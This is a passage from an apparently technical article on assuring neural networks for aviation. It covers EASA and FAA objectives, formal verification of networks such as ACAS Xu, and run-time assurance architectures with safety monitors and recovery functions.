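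If a simplification such as pruning or quantisation may change the model's behaviour, EASA requires the applicant to assess the effect and include it in the verification of the trained model (LM-06). Later conversions must not alter the behaviour beyond a tolerance that the applicant sets in advance (IMP-01, IMP-04). The applicant must then show that the model has kept the properties it had after training (IMP-06), assess any differences between the training computers and those on the aircraft (IMP-07), run the test set again on the converted model (IMP-08), and repeat the stability and robustness tests (IMP-09, IMP-10).

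The code that runs the model still goes through DO-178C (IMP-05). The hardware may be harder to approve than the code. EASA notes that graphics processors, which are well suited to running networks, have features that existing guidance doesn't cover, including complicated interference between tasks. Bezzecchi and colleagues add that engineers can check the fidelity of the converted model only after they have integrated the software and hardware.

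### Diligence or safety

A team can keep perfect records, have two people check every label, make its training reproducible, and still produce a network that misses one runway in fifty. The FAA has a similar reservation about the draft standard, so it asks applicants about six characteristics of the trained model. Most of these have a close counterpart among EASA's objectives, although the match below is approximate.

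| FAA characteristic | Nearest EASA objectives | What it would mean for the wheels-up network |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | LM-09, IMP-08 | How often the alarm agrees with the pilots' marks |
| Behaviour inside and outside the ODD | LM-10, LM-13 | Silent at 1,000 feet; known response at 10,000 feet |
| Expected error | LM-04, LM-14 | The likely share of wrong answers in service |
| Level of confidence | LM-04 | The statistical confidence attached to the outputs |
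| Sensitivity | LM-12, IMP-09 | Whether a 10-foot error in height changes the answer |
| Completeness of the data | DM-07, DM-08 | Recordings at every valid height |

EASA's process therefore includes measuring the trained network, and the applicant uses the test results in the safety assessment. Besides showing care, the records provide evidence that the test data were independent, representative and correctly labelled. An error limit holds only if they were, and nobody can establish this by examining the finished network. For example, nobody can tell from a 99% score alone whether the test images were near copies of the training images.

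This reply is convincing for errors common enough to measure. With a few hundred thousand independent samples, an applicant can draw firm conclusions about errors that occur once in 100,000 samples. For rarer errors, and for combinations of conditions that no one thought to collect, the applicant can point mainly to its good practice. Under DO-178C, careful work doesn't demonstrate a failure rate either, but a reviewer can at least read the requirements and the code to look for what the tests missed.

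### What an update reopens

When a programmer changes one line of conventional code, the trace links show which requirements and tests the change affects. EASA's concept paper provides something comparable for neural networks by listing four kinds of change to an approved model.

| Change | EASA's example | What the applicant has to redo |
|---|---|---|
| Place of use | A function approved at one airport moves to another | ODD ranges, new data, training results, error limits, verification and most of the implementation work |
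| Task | An aircraft detector is to detect drones | Practically everything |
| Training tools | A newer version of the training software | All the learning and implementation objectives; the existing data remain valid |
| Computer in the aircraft | New hardware runs the same model | The implementation objectives; the data and learning evidence mostly remain valid |

The final checks on data, learning and implementation apply every time.

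Developers often use transfer learning, in which they take a network trained for a different task and retrain it for their own. EASA requires them to address nearly all the data, learning and implementation objectives again, so transfer learning saves training effort but little assurance work. The applicant must also analyse functions of the original network that the new system does not use and prepare to deactivate them (RU-03). This resembles DO-178C's treatment of deactivated code, but functions in a network may share weights. If the original network detected cats, for example, engineers could ignore that output, but they couldn't simply switch off the weights that detect cats, because those weights may also help to detect aircraft.

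The four changes do not include retraining the same network for the same job with more data, which is the most ordinary update. Retraining can alter every weight, so the applicant would presumably have to check the new data and repeat the learning and implementation objectives, as it would after changing training tools. EASA doesn't accept networks that keep learning in service, so each new version has to complete this process before it flies. If the engineers retrained because they had studied failures in the test set, they would also need new test data. For an error rate of 1 in 100,000, they would have to collect and label another 300,000 independent images.

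## Proving properties of a trained network

A test set can support claims about errors that occur once in 100,000 samples, but hardly any claims about much rarer errors. A proof covers every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody thought to collect. The formal methods supplement to DO-178C lets developers replace some tests of hand-written code with proofs. Researchers have built tools that prove properties of neural networks.

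### Bounding the wheels-up network

Engineers first write down the property they want to prove. For the wheels-up network, it could be that with the wheels up, the score stays below zero at every height from 520 to 2,500 feet, so the alarm stays silent. Testing each whole foot would take about 2,000 runs and would not prove the property for the heights in between.

The simplest method of proof is interval bound propagation. It starts with the range of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the range of values that each unit could take. With the wheels up and height in thousands of feet, the calculation is:

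unit 1 = max(0, 1.1 − 1.9 × height), which lies between 0 and 0.112

unit 2 = max(0, 0.7 × height − 1.3), which lies between 0 and 0.45

score ≤ 2.1 × 0.112 + 0.6 × 0.45 − 0.3 = 0.205

The bound is above zero, so the method fails to prove the property. But the property is true, because the highest score in this range is −0.03, at 2,500 feet. The bound is too loose because it combines the highest value of unit 1, which occurs at 520 feet, with the highest value of unit 2, which occurs at 2,500 feet, and an aircraft can't be at both heights at once.

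One remedy is to split the range at 1,000 feet. Between 520 and 1,000 feet, unit 2 is always off, and the same calculation gives a score of at most −0.065. Between 1,000 and 2,500 feet, unit 1 is always off, and the score is at most −0.03. Both limits are below zero, so together they prove the property.

A tool can also divide the problem into cases by the states of the units instead of by height. Each unit is a rectified linear unit (ReLU), which is either active or inactive. Once the tool assumes a state for every unit, the score is a linear formula whose maximum is easy to find. For the wheels-up network, the tool needs to check only three combinations of states, because the two units are never both active.

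Tighter bounds can make splitting unnecessary. Linear bound propagation bounds each unit's output from above with a sloped line instead of a constant. Over this range, the line for unit 1 falls from 0.112 to 0 while the line for unit 2 rises from 0 to 0.45. Combining them gives an upper bound on the score that rises from −0.065 at 520 feet to −0.03 at 2,500 feet, which proves the property in one step.

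If the engineers had used a verifier to check the property at every height from 500 to 50,000 feet, it would have returned a counterexample, an input that breaks the property, such as 10,000 feet. They would not have needed any recordings from that height to find the fault.

### Why the exact problem is hard

Each extra ReLU unit doubles the number of possible combinations of active and inactive units. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reluplex* that deciding whether a ReLU network can break a property is NP-complete. Checking whether a given input breaks the property is quick, but finding such an input is as hard as solving a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method.

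Checking is easy because a counterexample is just an input, and running the network on it once shows whether it breaks the property. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues translated a known hard puzzle, called 3-SAT, into a network. The puzzle has a set of switches and a list of clauses such as "switch 1 is on, or switch 2 is on, or switch 5 is off". The question is whether any setting of the switches satisfies all the clauses at once. One unit can check a clause:

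result = 1 − max(0, 1 − (a + b + c))

Each letter is 1 if its part of the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The result is 0 when all three parts are false and 1 otherwise. The network adds up these results, so with 50 clauses its output can reach 50 only if some setting satisfies every clause. (A few extra units handle inputs between 0 and 1.) A tool that could quickly find the highest output of any network could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle.

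This result describes the worst case. Many units in a real network stay either active or inactive across the whole range of inputs the engineers care about, so a tool can often ignore them. A developer who plans to rely on a proof still can't be sure beforehand that the tool will finish in a reasonable time.

### The collision-avoidance table

Katz and colleagues tried their method on a system with an unusually complete specification, the version of Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X) for unmanned aircraft. This version, called ACAS Xu, advises aircraft to turn. ACAS X is the planned successor to the device that large airliners must carry to warn pilots of an impending mid-air collision and advise them how to avoid it. It bases its advice on calculations that weigh the risk of collision against the nuisance of unnecessary alerts.

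Developers of ACAS Xu stored the system's advice for each combination of sensor measurements in a lookup table. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes according to Katz and colleagues, and 4 gigabytes according to Pagetti (2023). That is a lot of memory for certified avionics, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the table. They first used one network and later 45 smaller ones, which need less than 3 megabytes in total.

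The table has seven inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), its relative heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers divided the last two inputs into steps and trained one network for each combination, so each network has five inputs. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and scores five options: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system advises the option with the lowest score. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn is 3.

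Developers had previously tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues considered simulation insufficient to rule out errors in the answers a network gives between the table's entries.

### What Reluplex proved

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way of solving sets of linear equations and inequalities. It lets a unit's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and corrects them as it searches, splitting the unit into active and inactive cases only if repeated corrections fail. Splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to determine the states of the rest. On eight simple queries, Reluplex answered all eight in 2 to 93 seconds, while none of five general-purpose solvers answered more than three within a four-hour limit.

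The researchers then tried ten properties that matter for collision avoidance. The times below are totals over the networks that gave an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| 2. Similar conditions: "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | Proved for 1, false for 35 | 23 hours |
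| 3 and 4. Intruder directly ahead: the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | Proved | 11 hours |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: the advice is "strong right" | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| 6, 9 and 10. Consistent advice in a particular region | 1 each | Proved | 83 hours |
| 7. Large vertical separation: the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation after "weak left": the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | False | 11 hours |

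The two properties were false for different reasons. For property 8, Reluplex found an input where the network disagreed with the table. Simulations had already shown signs of this discrepancy, and the researchers expected retraining to remove it. For property 2, they judged the networks' behaviour acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice, so they may keep advising a turn even when the intruder is far away. Here the written property was wrong. Rushby also blames faulty requirements for nearly all failures of conventional flight software.

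Verification tools have since become much faster, and they now routinely answer questions that took Reluplex days or that it never answered. Researchers have compared these tools every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools answered all 186 combinations of ACAS Xu networks and properties within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. Some of this gain may come from familiarity, because developers have had years to tune their tools to these networks. The organisers want to reduce such tuning.

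### From one piece of advice to a whole encounter

The ten properties do not prove that two aircraft will stay apart, because each property covers a single piece of advice and a collision depends on a sequence of them. After each piece of advice, the aircraft turns, the sensors report new positions, and a network gives new advice. This may be a different network, since the previous advice determines which one is used. Katz and colleagues left this problem to later work.

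Other researchers have since analysed the whole loop. They start with a set of possible encounters and use bounds on the networks' outputs to find all the advice the system could give in that set. They then calculate every position the aircraft could reach and repeat the process for the next decision. The bounds are loose, and the looseness can accumulate from step to step, so some researchers divide the starting positions into small regions and verify these in parallel. The result also depends on the assumed motion of both the aircraft and the intruder.

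VNN-COMP now includes problems of this kind. In one set, the network combines a controller, a model of the vehicle's motion and a safety certificate (a function that marks some states as safe). The tools must prove or disprove, over the entire range of states, that every state marked safe respects the safety limits and that the system never leaves the marked region. Three tools settled all 12 problems, half of them by finding a counterexample. These systems have only two to six state variables, such as position and speed.

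Two tools settled all 80 questions in a second set, which covered the stability of a small drone's controller. Another small neural network, trained to approximate the physics, models the drone's motion in these questions, so the proofs apply to that approximation.

### Keeping part of the table

If the networks disagree with the table in some places, engineers can keep those parts of the table. *Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour et al., 2021) proposes a hybrid design based on this idea. Before the system flies, engineers try to prove, region by region, that the networks agree with the table. The system uses the networks in regions where the proof succeeds, and conventional software called a safety net uses the stored table entries everywhere else.

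A failed proof therefore increases memory use but doesn't reduce safety. If, for illustration, verification succeeded for 95% of a 2-gigabyte table, the other 5% would still take up about 100 megabytes, more than 30 times as much as the networks. A better verifier would shrink that remainder without any change to the networks. Werner and colleagues point out that compressing the table with networks alone loses information, whereas the safety net keeps the stored advice correct.

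The table itself can be wrong. Agreement with it shows that the compression preserved the designers' advice, but establishing that this advice prevents collisions requires separate evidence.

ACAS Xu has become a standard example in work on certification. *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques* applies patterns for structured safety arguments to it, in preparation for the ED-324/ARP6983 standard. EASA chose it as one of three test cases for its MLEAP project, along with transcribing air traffic control speech and inspecting aircraft from images. It is a favourable example because a table of the correct outputs already exists, which is true of few proposed uses of neural networks.

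### ForMuLA

EASA and Collins Aerospace studied a less favourable case in a joint project, Formal Methods Use for Learning Assurance (ForMuLA), which reported in April 2023. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* gives the aim as finding opportunities to use formal methods in assuring machine-learning systems, particularly neural networks. The project focused on EASA's learning assurance objectives for the stability of the training algorithm and the trained model. Cofer (2023), of Collins, says that the partners proposed formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance" for a set of key objectives, and that EASA validated these.

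The example was a network that uses a series of sensor readings to estimate how much longer a component, such as a bearing or pump, will last. Airlines could use the estimate to replace parts only when they need to. Engineers don't know the correct answer for every possible series of readings, but they know some properties that any good estimate must have.

Collins has given VNN-COMP three networks for this task, with three kinds of property:

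- Robustness: changing 2 to 16 of the sensor readings by between 5% and 40% must not change the estimate too much.
- Monotonicity: when certain readings shift steadily in one direction, the estimate must move in the expected direction. For example, more wear should not lengthen the predicted life.
- "If-then" rules: when the readings lie in given ranges, the estimate must lie in a given range.

The networks have 60,000 to 262,000 weights and 400 to 800 inputs, compared with about 13,000 weights and five inputs for an ACAS Xu network. In 2026, seven tools proved 45 of the 62 properties in question and disproved the other 17.

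Such properties constrain a network much less than a table would. A network that always predicted 500 hours would pass the robustness test, and also the monotonicity test if the rule only forbids movement in the wrong direction. Only an if-then rule would catch it. The robustness and monotonicity properties also apply only around points that the engineers picked at random from the test data.

### What verifiers could handle in 2026

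The 2026 competition ran 13 tools on 24 main sets of problems, most with time limits of seconds or minutes per problem. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of 3,373 problems, proving the property in 1,982 and finding a counterexample in 1,182. Like the other leading tools, it combines linear bounds with splitting and runs on graphics processors.

The size of a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. The winner proved all 18 properties in a problem set for VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million weights. But each property concerned slightly altered versions of one photograph, and in some cases only a single pixel could change. By contrast, no tool proved any property of three networks that recognise traffic signs and have at most 1.8 million weights. In 36 of 45 cases, the winner found changes to the image that made the network misclassify it, and it left the other nine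 unsettled. Two of these networks correctly identify more than 95% of the German signs in their test set.

A verifier can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect, a category that includes claiming a violation without supplying a valid counterexample. An unfinished tool gave 955 of the incorrect answers, but NeuralSAT, which came fourth, gave 94. The winner gave one, on a set of problems with counterexamples hidden in them to catch unreliable tools. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers describe it as "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI system wrote much of the program.

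Developers who replaced tests with a verifier's proofs would have to qualify the verifier under DO-178C. That would be difficult for a large, fast-changing program that runs on graphics processors. The organisers' long-term goal is for each tool to output its proof in a form that another program can check. The checker could be much simpler than the verifier, and might be the only part that needs the strictest scrutiny.

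### Proofs about numbers the computer cannot store

Most verifiers analyse an ideal network that calculates with exact numbers, but an aircraft's computer rounds its results. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) gives the example of 2^53 + 1 − 2^53, which equals 1. In the common 64-bit format, a computer that adds first can get 0, because it rounds 2^53 + 1 to 2^53, while one that subtracts first gets 1. The same network can therefore produce slightly different outputs depending on the number format and the order of operations, and a proof about the ideal network may not hold for the one in the aircraft.

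The proof for the wheels-up network leaves a margin of 0.03 below zero, which is far larger than ordinary rounding errors. Rounding is most dangerous for properties that hold only narrowly, and for large networks, where small errors pass through many layers. Reluplex was also vulnerable to rounding errors. Its developers checked for accumulated errors and corrected them, but acknowledged that this didn't guarantee a correct answer.

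Engineers could instead verify the program that runs the network, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) explains that software verification tools do not cope well with large networks, so practitioners go back to exact numbers or replace proof with testing. It also shows that rounding can break an obvious mathematical property. With exact numbers, SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU, never decreases as its input rises, but a 32-bit version sometimes does.

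Rounding also makes the competition hard to judge. In earlier years the organisers accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "disproved" it, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample's input has to meet the limits exactly, and the organisers run every counterexample on one fixed version of the software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline cases repeatable but does not settle which tool is right.

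### When nobody can write the property

ACAS Xu could be checked against a table, and the bearing estimator against at least some physical rules. A network that detects runways or pedestrians has no such reference. Engineers need to prove that a runway detector finds the runway in every image that contains one, but they have no formula that defines which images contain a runway, and if they had one, they could use it instead of the network.

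Proofs are therefore most complete for the tasks that least need learning. The ACAS Xu networks compress an existing lookup table without adding knowledge to it. This is useful, but it is a different kind of task from finding a runway at dusk.

One way around this is to get the properties from the network itself. Brat's *Are we ready for the first EASA guidance* describes a NASA tool called Prophecy, which looks for likely rules in a trained network, of the form "inputs in this region always give this answer", and then tries to prove them. The paper proposes using it for EASA's objective of testing a model against its requirements. For the wheels-up network, such a tool might prove that the alarm always sounds above 2,600 feet with the wheels up. An engineer would see at once that this behavior is wrong. But a rule about groups of pixels or hidden units is much harder to judge, and someone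 still has to decide what the network should have done.

Robustness is the most common substitute for a full specification. The engineer takes an image with a known label and uses a verifier to try to prove that no small change to the image alters the network's answer. This doesn't require a formal definition of a runway, because the original image is already labeled and a tiny change doesn't move the runway. The method applies to any classifier and addresses a real weakness. Katz and colleagues tested one ACAS Xu network at five arbitrary points and found two where shifting the inputs by at most 0.05 could change the advice. At both points, they proved that a shift of up to 0.025 could not.

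Verifiers can handle only very small changes, though. Ladner and colleagues give results for image classifiers trained specifically to be robust and easier to verify. The best of these on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, labels 84% of the test images correctly. For 66% of the test images, the verifier could prove that the label stays correct when every pixel value changes by up to 2 steps out of 255. A network trained for changes of up to 8 steps labels 57% of the test images correctly, and the verifier could guarantee the label under those changes for only 35% of the test images.

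Another set of problems concerns camera movement, which is closer to what happens in service. The tools proved 93 of 100 properties, but the camera moves by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre, far less than a camera shakes on a landing aircraft. Even a perfect result would cover only images close to those the engineers already had, not a runway unlike any of them.

A more ambitious approach is to connect the network being verified to a generator, a second network trained to turn a few numbers into a realistic picture. The combined network has only a few inputs, and each has a meaning that engineers can use in a property. One set of problems in the competition uses a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. The combined network's inputs are the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings.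 Nine tools settled all 60 questions, proving in 59 of them that the controller's output stays close to a simpler formula, which engineers can then use to analyse how the aircraft will move.

This approach produces statements about position and heading instead of pixels, and it is probably the best available answer to the problem, but it depends heavily on the generator. In another set, a generator draws a vehicle at a requested distance and a second network estimates the distance from the picture. The best tools proved 8 of 21 properties and found counterexamples to 12. These counterexamples are hard to interpret because the second network may have misjudged the picture or the generator may have drawn the vehicle at the wrong distance.

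A successful proof has a similar gap, because it covers only the images the generator can produce. The generator must represent every change in light, weather and taxiway paint with two numbers. If its training images contained no snow, the proof is unlikely to cover snow either, and engineers would have to check the training data to find the omission because the proof's result would not show it.

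## Placing a network inside conventionally verified software

Verifiers can prove useful properties of small networks with a few numerical inputs, but very little about a network that reads camera images. Engineers need to prove less about the network if they put it inside conventional software that keeps the aircraft safe when the network is wrong. The safety argument then depends mainly on that software, which they can certify in the usual way. This approach, called run-time assurance, is the most common proposal for using a network in a safety-critical role.

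### The Simplex architecture

In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the idea to control engineers who proposed the "Simplex architecture" in 1998. A Simplex system has two controllers for the same job. One performs well but is too complicated to verify, and the other is simpler and verified but may perform worse. If a monitor detects that the aircraft is getting too close to a limit, a switch hands control to the simpler controller. When the safety monitors that Rushby described intervene, the aircraft loses the function, whereas a Simplex system keeps it at lower performance.

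Researchers still start from this design. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) bases run-time protection on it because complete verification of realistic learned systems is still infeasible.

### The aviation standard

ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), or F3269-21, is the second edition of a standard that ASTM, an American standards body, first published in 2017. It offers run-time assurance as an alternative to showing during development that a function is safe. The standard's name for the untrusted part is the "complex function", which could be a network or a bought-in program with no certification records. In operation, the system works like this:

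1. An input manager checks the sensor data for consistency, so that the trusted parts don't act on bad readings.
2. The complex function produces a command.
3. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the aircraft, or of the complex function itself, with a threshold that the engineers set in advance.
4. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor directs the switch to a suitable recovery function.
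5. The recovery function keeps the aircraft in a safe state or brings it back to one.

Engineers develop every part except the complex function to the assurance level that the job requires. According to Nagarajan and colleagues, a level A job needs a level A monitor, switch and recovery function. For every condition in which the network will operate, engineers need a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they must build it or forbid operation in that condition. They must also prevent "chattering", in which the system switches rapidly back and forth at the threshold.

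This design could make updates much cheaper. Developers who retrain a network must revisit most of its learning assurance, but ASTM intends its standard to let them change the complex function after certification with little change to the approval. It is less clear how much an airliner manufacturer would benefit. ASTM wrote the standard with drones in mind and says only that it may apply to aspects of crewed aircraft, and EASA may give a network no credit for its place in a larger system.

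### A taxiing aircraft

*Towards Quantification of Assurance for Learning-enabled Components* (2023) describes a network that could steer an aircraft along a taxiway. The network takes colour images of 360 by 200 pixels from a camera on the wing and outputs one number, the aircraft's distance to the left or right of the centreline. It has about 100 layers and more than two million weights.

Although nobody can specify the network's job pixel by pixel, the safety requirement is easy to write, for example that the aircraft must never be more than 5 metres from the centreline. (This and the other figures in the calculation are illustrative.) The recovery function is to straighten the nose wheel and brake to a halt. The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches 5 metres, because the aircraft keeps drifting while it stops. The margin it needs is:

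margin = (v × t + v² ÷ 2a) × sin θ + e

The speed is v, and t is the time between crossing the threshold and the brakes taking effect, so v × t is the distance covered before braking starts. The braking distance is v² ÷ 2a, where a is the deceleration. The largest angle the aircraft could make with the centreline when braking starts is θ, and multiplying by sin θ converts forward distance into sideways drift. The largest error in the monitor's own position estimate is e.

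With a reaction time of 0.5 seconds, a deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, an angle of 5 degrees and a position error of 0.5 metres, the results are:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Sideways drift | Margin | The monitor must act at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s (10 knots) | 8.8 m | 0.8 m | 1.3 m | 3.7 m from the centreline |
| 10 m/s (19 knots) | 30 m | 2.6 m | 3.1 m | 1.9 m |
| 15 m/s (29 knots) | 63.8 m | 5.6 m | 6.1 m | No threshold is safe |

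At 15 metres per second, the aircraft could break the limit even if it was still on the centreline when the monitor acted, so the designers would have to forbid that speed. On a slippery taxiway where the aircraft can decelerate at only 1 metre per second squared, they would have to forbid 10 metres per second too. The calculation depends only on speed, brakes and sensors, which engineers already know how to analyse, and not on how the network works.

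Collins Aerospace built a system of this kind for the Assured Autonomy programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. *Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes its three commands: normal, slow and halt. Slowing down shortens the stopping distance and gives the network time to improve its estimate, which avoids unnecessary stops on the runway.

The monitors do not use the network's estimate. One calculates position from GPS velocity, another looks for the painted line with conventional image processing, and a third adds up the aircraft's measured accelerations. The system uses whichever has the highest confidence. The third is a last resort because its error grows quickly. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared becomes a position error of half a metre after 10 seconds and 4.5 metres after 30. At 5 metres per second,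 the formula leaves no safe threshold after about 29 seconds, so an aircraft relying only on the third monitor would have to stop before then.

To test the design, Collins deliberately trained networks badly. One learned only from morning images and then had to steer at 4 p.m., and another learned only from afternoon images and had to steer at noon. Cofer reports that the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe, but he does not give error rates.

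### Flight tests

The stopping calculation is harder in the air because the aircraft has to manoeuvre instead of braking. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repeatedly simulates the recovery manoeuvre from the aircraft's current position. If the simulated aircraft completes the manoeuvre within every limit, there is still a safe way out. As the smallest margin in the simulation shrinks, the system gradually blends more of the recovery command into the pilot's command.

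They tested it in September 2024 on the X-62, a modified F-16, with the US Air Force Test Pilot School. The recovery manoeuvre was a level 180-degree turn. Over five flights and 14 test points, a pilot tried to exceed the height and g-force limits and leave the permitted airspace. In one test the pilot tried to climb through a ceiling of 22,700 feet and then descend through a floor of 18,700 feet, and the aircraft stayed between them. The only violations were of the g-force limit, which the aircraft exceeded by fractions of a g because it responds to commands with a slight delay.

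The pilot was human, although the system would treat a network's commands in the same way. Fourteen successes are also weak statistical evidence, because they would be consistent with a failure rate of up to 19% even if the test points had been independent and typical of service. The mathematical proof that the aircraft stays within its limits is stronger evidence, but it uses a simplified model of the aircraft, and the overshoots came from a delay that the designers chose to handle only approximately.

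Other groups have tested neural networks in flight. Cofer's slides *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describe a test aircraft in which a neural network plans a route around other traffic, a conventional planner produces an alternative, and a selector predicts both paths and chooses one. The slides list scenarios with a moving storm cell and with an intentionally defective network. *Demonstrating Reinforcement Learning and Run Time Assurance for Spacecraft Inspection* (2024) reports that the Air Force Research Laboratory used drones to demonstrate learned controllers with run-time assurance. NASA researchers Ancel et al. (2024) flew drones with a safety system that runs independently of the unassured autopilot, estimates risk during the flight and starts a contingency manoeuvre, either automatically or through the pilot.

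### When the monitor has to see

The taxiing example works because a GPS receiver can check the network's answer. If a second network looked for other aircraft on the taxiway, a monitor could tell that it had missed one only if the monitor could also detect aircraft, which is the task the engineers couldn't write a program for. Cofer lists this as a potential problem with the whole approach, asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network.

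A different sensor can help. In an experimental Boeing system that EASA uses as an example, a laser scanner (LIDAR) detects obstacles during taxiing, and Boeing plans to add cameras to identify them. A rule such as "stop if anything solid is within stopping distance" doesn't require the system to recognise the obstacle. But a laser scanner that measures only distance would miss a painted line marking where the aircraft must wait, because the paint is flat.

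### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Another approach is to monitor the network's inputs. An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from the training data and raises an alarm when the difference exceeds a threshold. It might measure the distance to the nearest training example or look for unusual patterns of activity in the hidden units. Cima and colleagues regard this kind of monitoring as a prerequisite for guaranteeing performance on unseen data, since an error limit from a test set applies only to inputs like those in the set.

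For the wheels-up network, the detector is one line of code that raises an alarm above 1,500 feet, where the training recordings stopped. It measures how unfamiliar an input is, which is only loosely related to whether the network is wrong. It would catch the network's false alarm at 10,000 feet, but it would also raise an alarm at 2,000 feet with the wheels up, where the network is correctly silent. It would miss the network's error at 502 feet, which is well inside the training data.

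EASA considers such checks relatively simple for a few numerical inputs and much more complicated for images. The usual detectors for images are also trained on data, so the applicant must assure a second learned component. If the safety argument depends on the detector, F3269 would require the detector to meet the full assurance level of the function.

In EASA's example, a camera-based landing aid disables its output when it detects an unfamiliar image or estimates high uncertainty. This is a modest use of a detector, because the pilot is already flying the aircraft and loses only some assistance when this happens.

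### False alarms

A detector that checks ten images a second and wrongly flags one normal image in 1,000 would raise 36 false alarms an hour. Engineers can raise the threshold, but then the detector misses more real problems. They can also require several alarms in a row, but this adds to the reaction time in the margin formula and helps less than it seems to, because consecutive images are similar. False alarms can be dangerous too. An aircraft that stops for no reason on an active runway is an obstacle to the next one landing, and pilots who get frequent false alarms may start to ignore them.

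In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a learned drone controller completed one difficult mission in 7 of 36 attempts, and in 6 of 36 when the researchers repeated the test. With a protective layer that could stop the drone or push it away from obstacles, it succeeded in 20 of 36 attempts in the first test and 19 of 36 in the second. The protected controller still failed in 86 of 180 attempts across all five missions, so the layer improved the controller but did not make it dependable.

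In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), a supervisor took control from a learned controller when a conflict with other traffic was developing, and later handed control back. The "lost-success rate", which measures how often interruptions spoil missions that would otherwise have succeeded, was about 0.47 for an ordinary learned controller and between 0.24 and 0.38 for controllers designed to cope with interruptions. The supervisor's manoeuvre can leave the aircraft in a situation that the network rarely encountered in training, so designers need to test the handover back to the network as well as the handover from it.

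### When there is nothing safe to switch to

Stopping is a good backup for an airliner on a taxiway but impossible in the air. For some missions, a crude alternative is to end the flight. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project that does this if the drone leaves its permitted area, so that it never reaches a populated one. This is acceptable only because nobody is on board and the drone flies over empty land.

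Several limits can also require conflicting manoeuvres, such as climbing to avoid the ground and descending to avoid another aircraft. F3269 requires the designer to set clear priorities so that the switch always receives a single instruction, but it does not specify what those priorities should be. Nagarajan and colleagues call for more research on this problem.

The pilot can also serve as the backup. In an example in the standard, contributed by an FAA specialist, a machine-learning autopilot has a conventional recovery function, with the pilot as a second line of defence. But pilots take time to react. If they took eight seconds, as the Lion Air crews did, the taxiing formula would require the monitor to alert them when the aircraft was only 0.5 metres off the centreline at 5 metres per second. At 10 metres per second, no threshold would be safe.

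*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) presents a design that doesn't require the backup controller to be verified in advance. Before the system carries out a command, a checker calculates whether the backup's plan would still keep the aircraft safe afterwards. If so, the system carries out the command and stores the plan; otherwise, it follows the last plan that passed. The backup can therefore be a network too. In a study of groups of F-16s, the design provably prevented collisions even though the networks sometimes gave unsafe commands. The checker still needs an accurate model of how the aircraft moves, and the system must start with a safe plan.

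### Channels that fail together

Instead of a monitor, engineers could install two networks and act only when both agree. Suppose each network fails once in 1,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million uses. Now suppose that 1% of each network's failures have a cause that affects both:

joint failures = 0.01 × 0.001 + (0.99 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.000011

The joint failure rate is 11 in a million, and shared causes account for ten of the 11. Adding a third network would not remove those ten if the same causes affect it too. Making every network twice as reliable would only roughly halve the joint rate, whereas it would cut the rate to a quarter if the failures were independent.

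Separate teams wrote Knight and Leveson's 27 programs, yet the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two networks often have more in common than two programs, because developers may train them on the same images and labels. A second Collins network trained on the same morning images would also have had no afternoon examples to learn from. Different random starting weights add some variety. Two versions of the wheels-up network might disagree at 10,000 feet, where their answers depend on those weights, and the disagreement would be a useful warning. But if pilots had mislabeled some recordings, both networks would learn the same mistake.

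Independence also takes many tests to demonstrate. At 95% confidence, about 3,000 failure-free tests are enough to show that one network fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but showing directly that two networks fail together less than once in a million uses takes about three million tests.

An accident requires the network to be wrong and its monitor to miss the error, so the important figure is how often the monitor fails when the network fails. Glare can make a network and an image-processing monitor fail together if they share a camera, but it doesn't affect a monitor that uses GPS.

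### Using machine learning only during design

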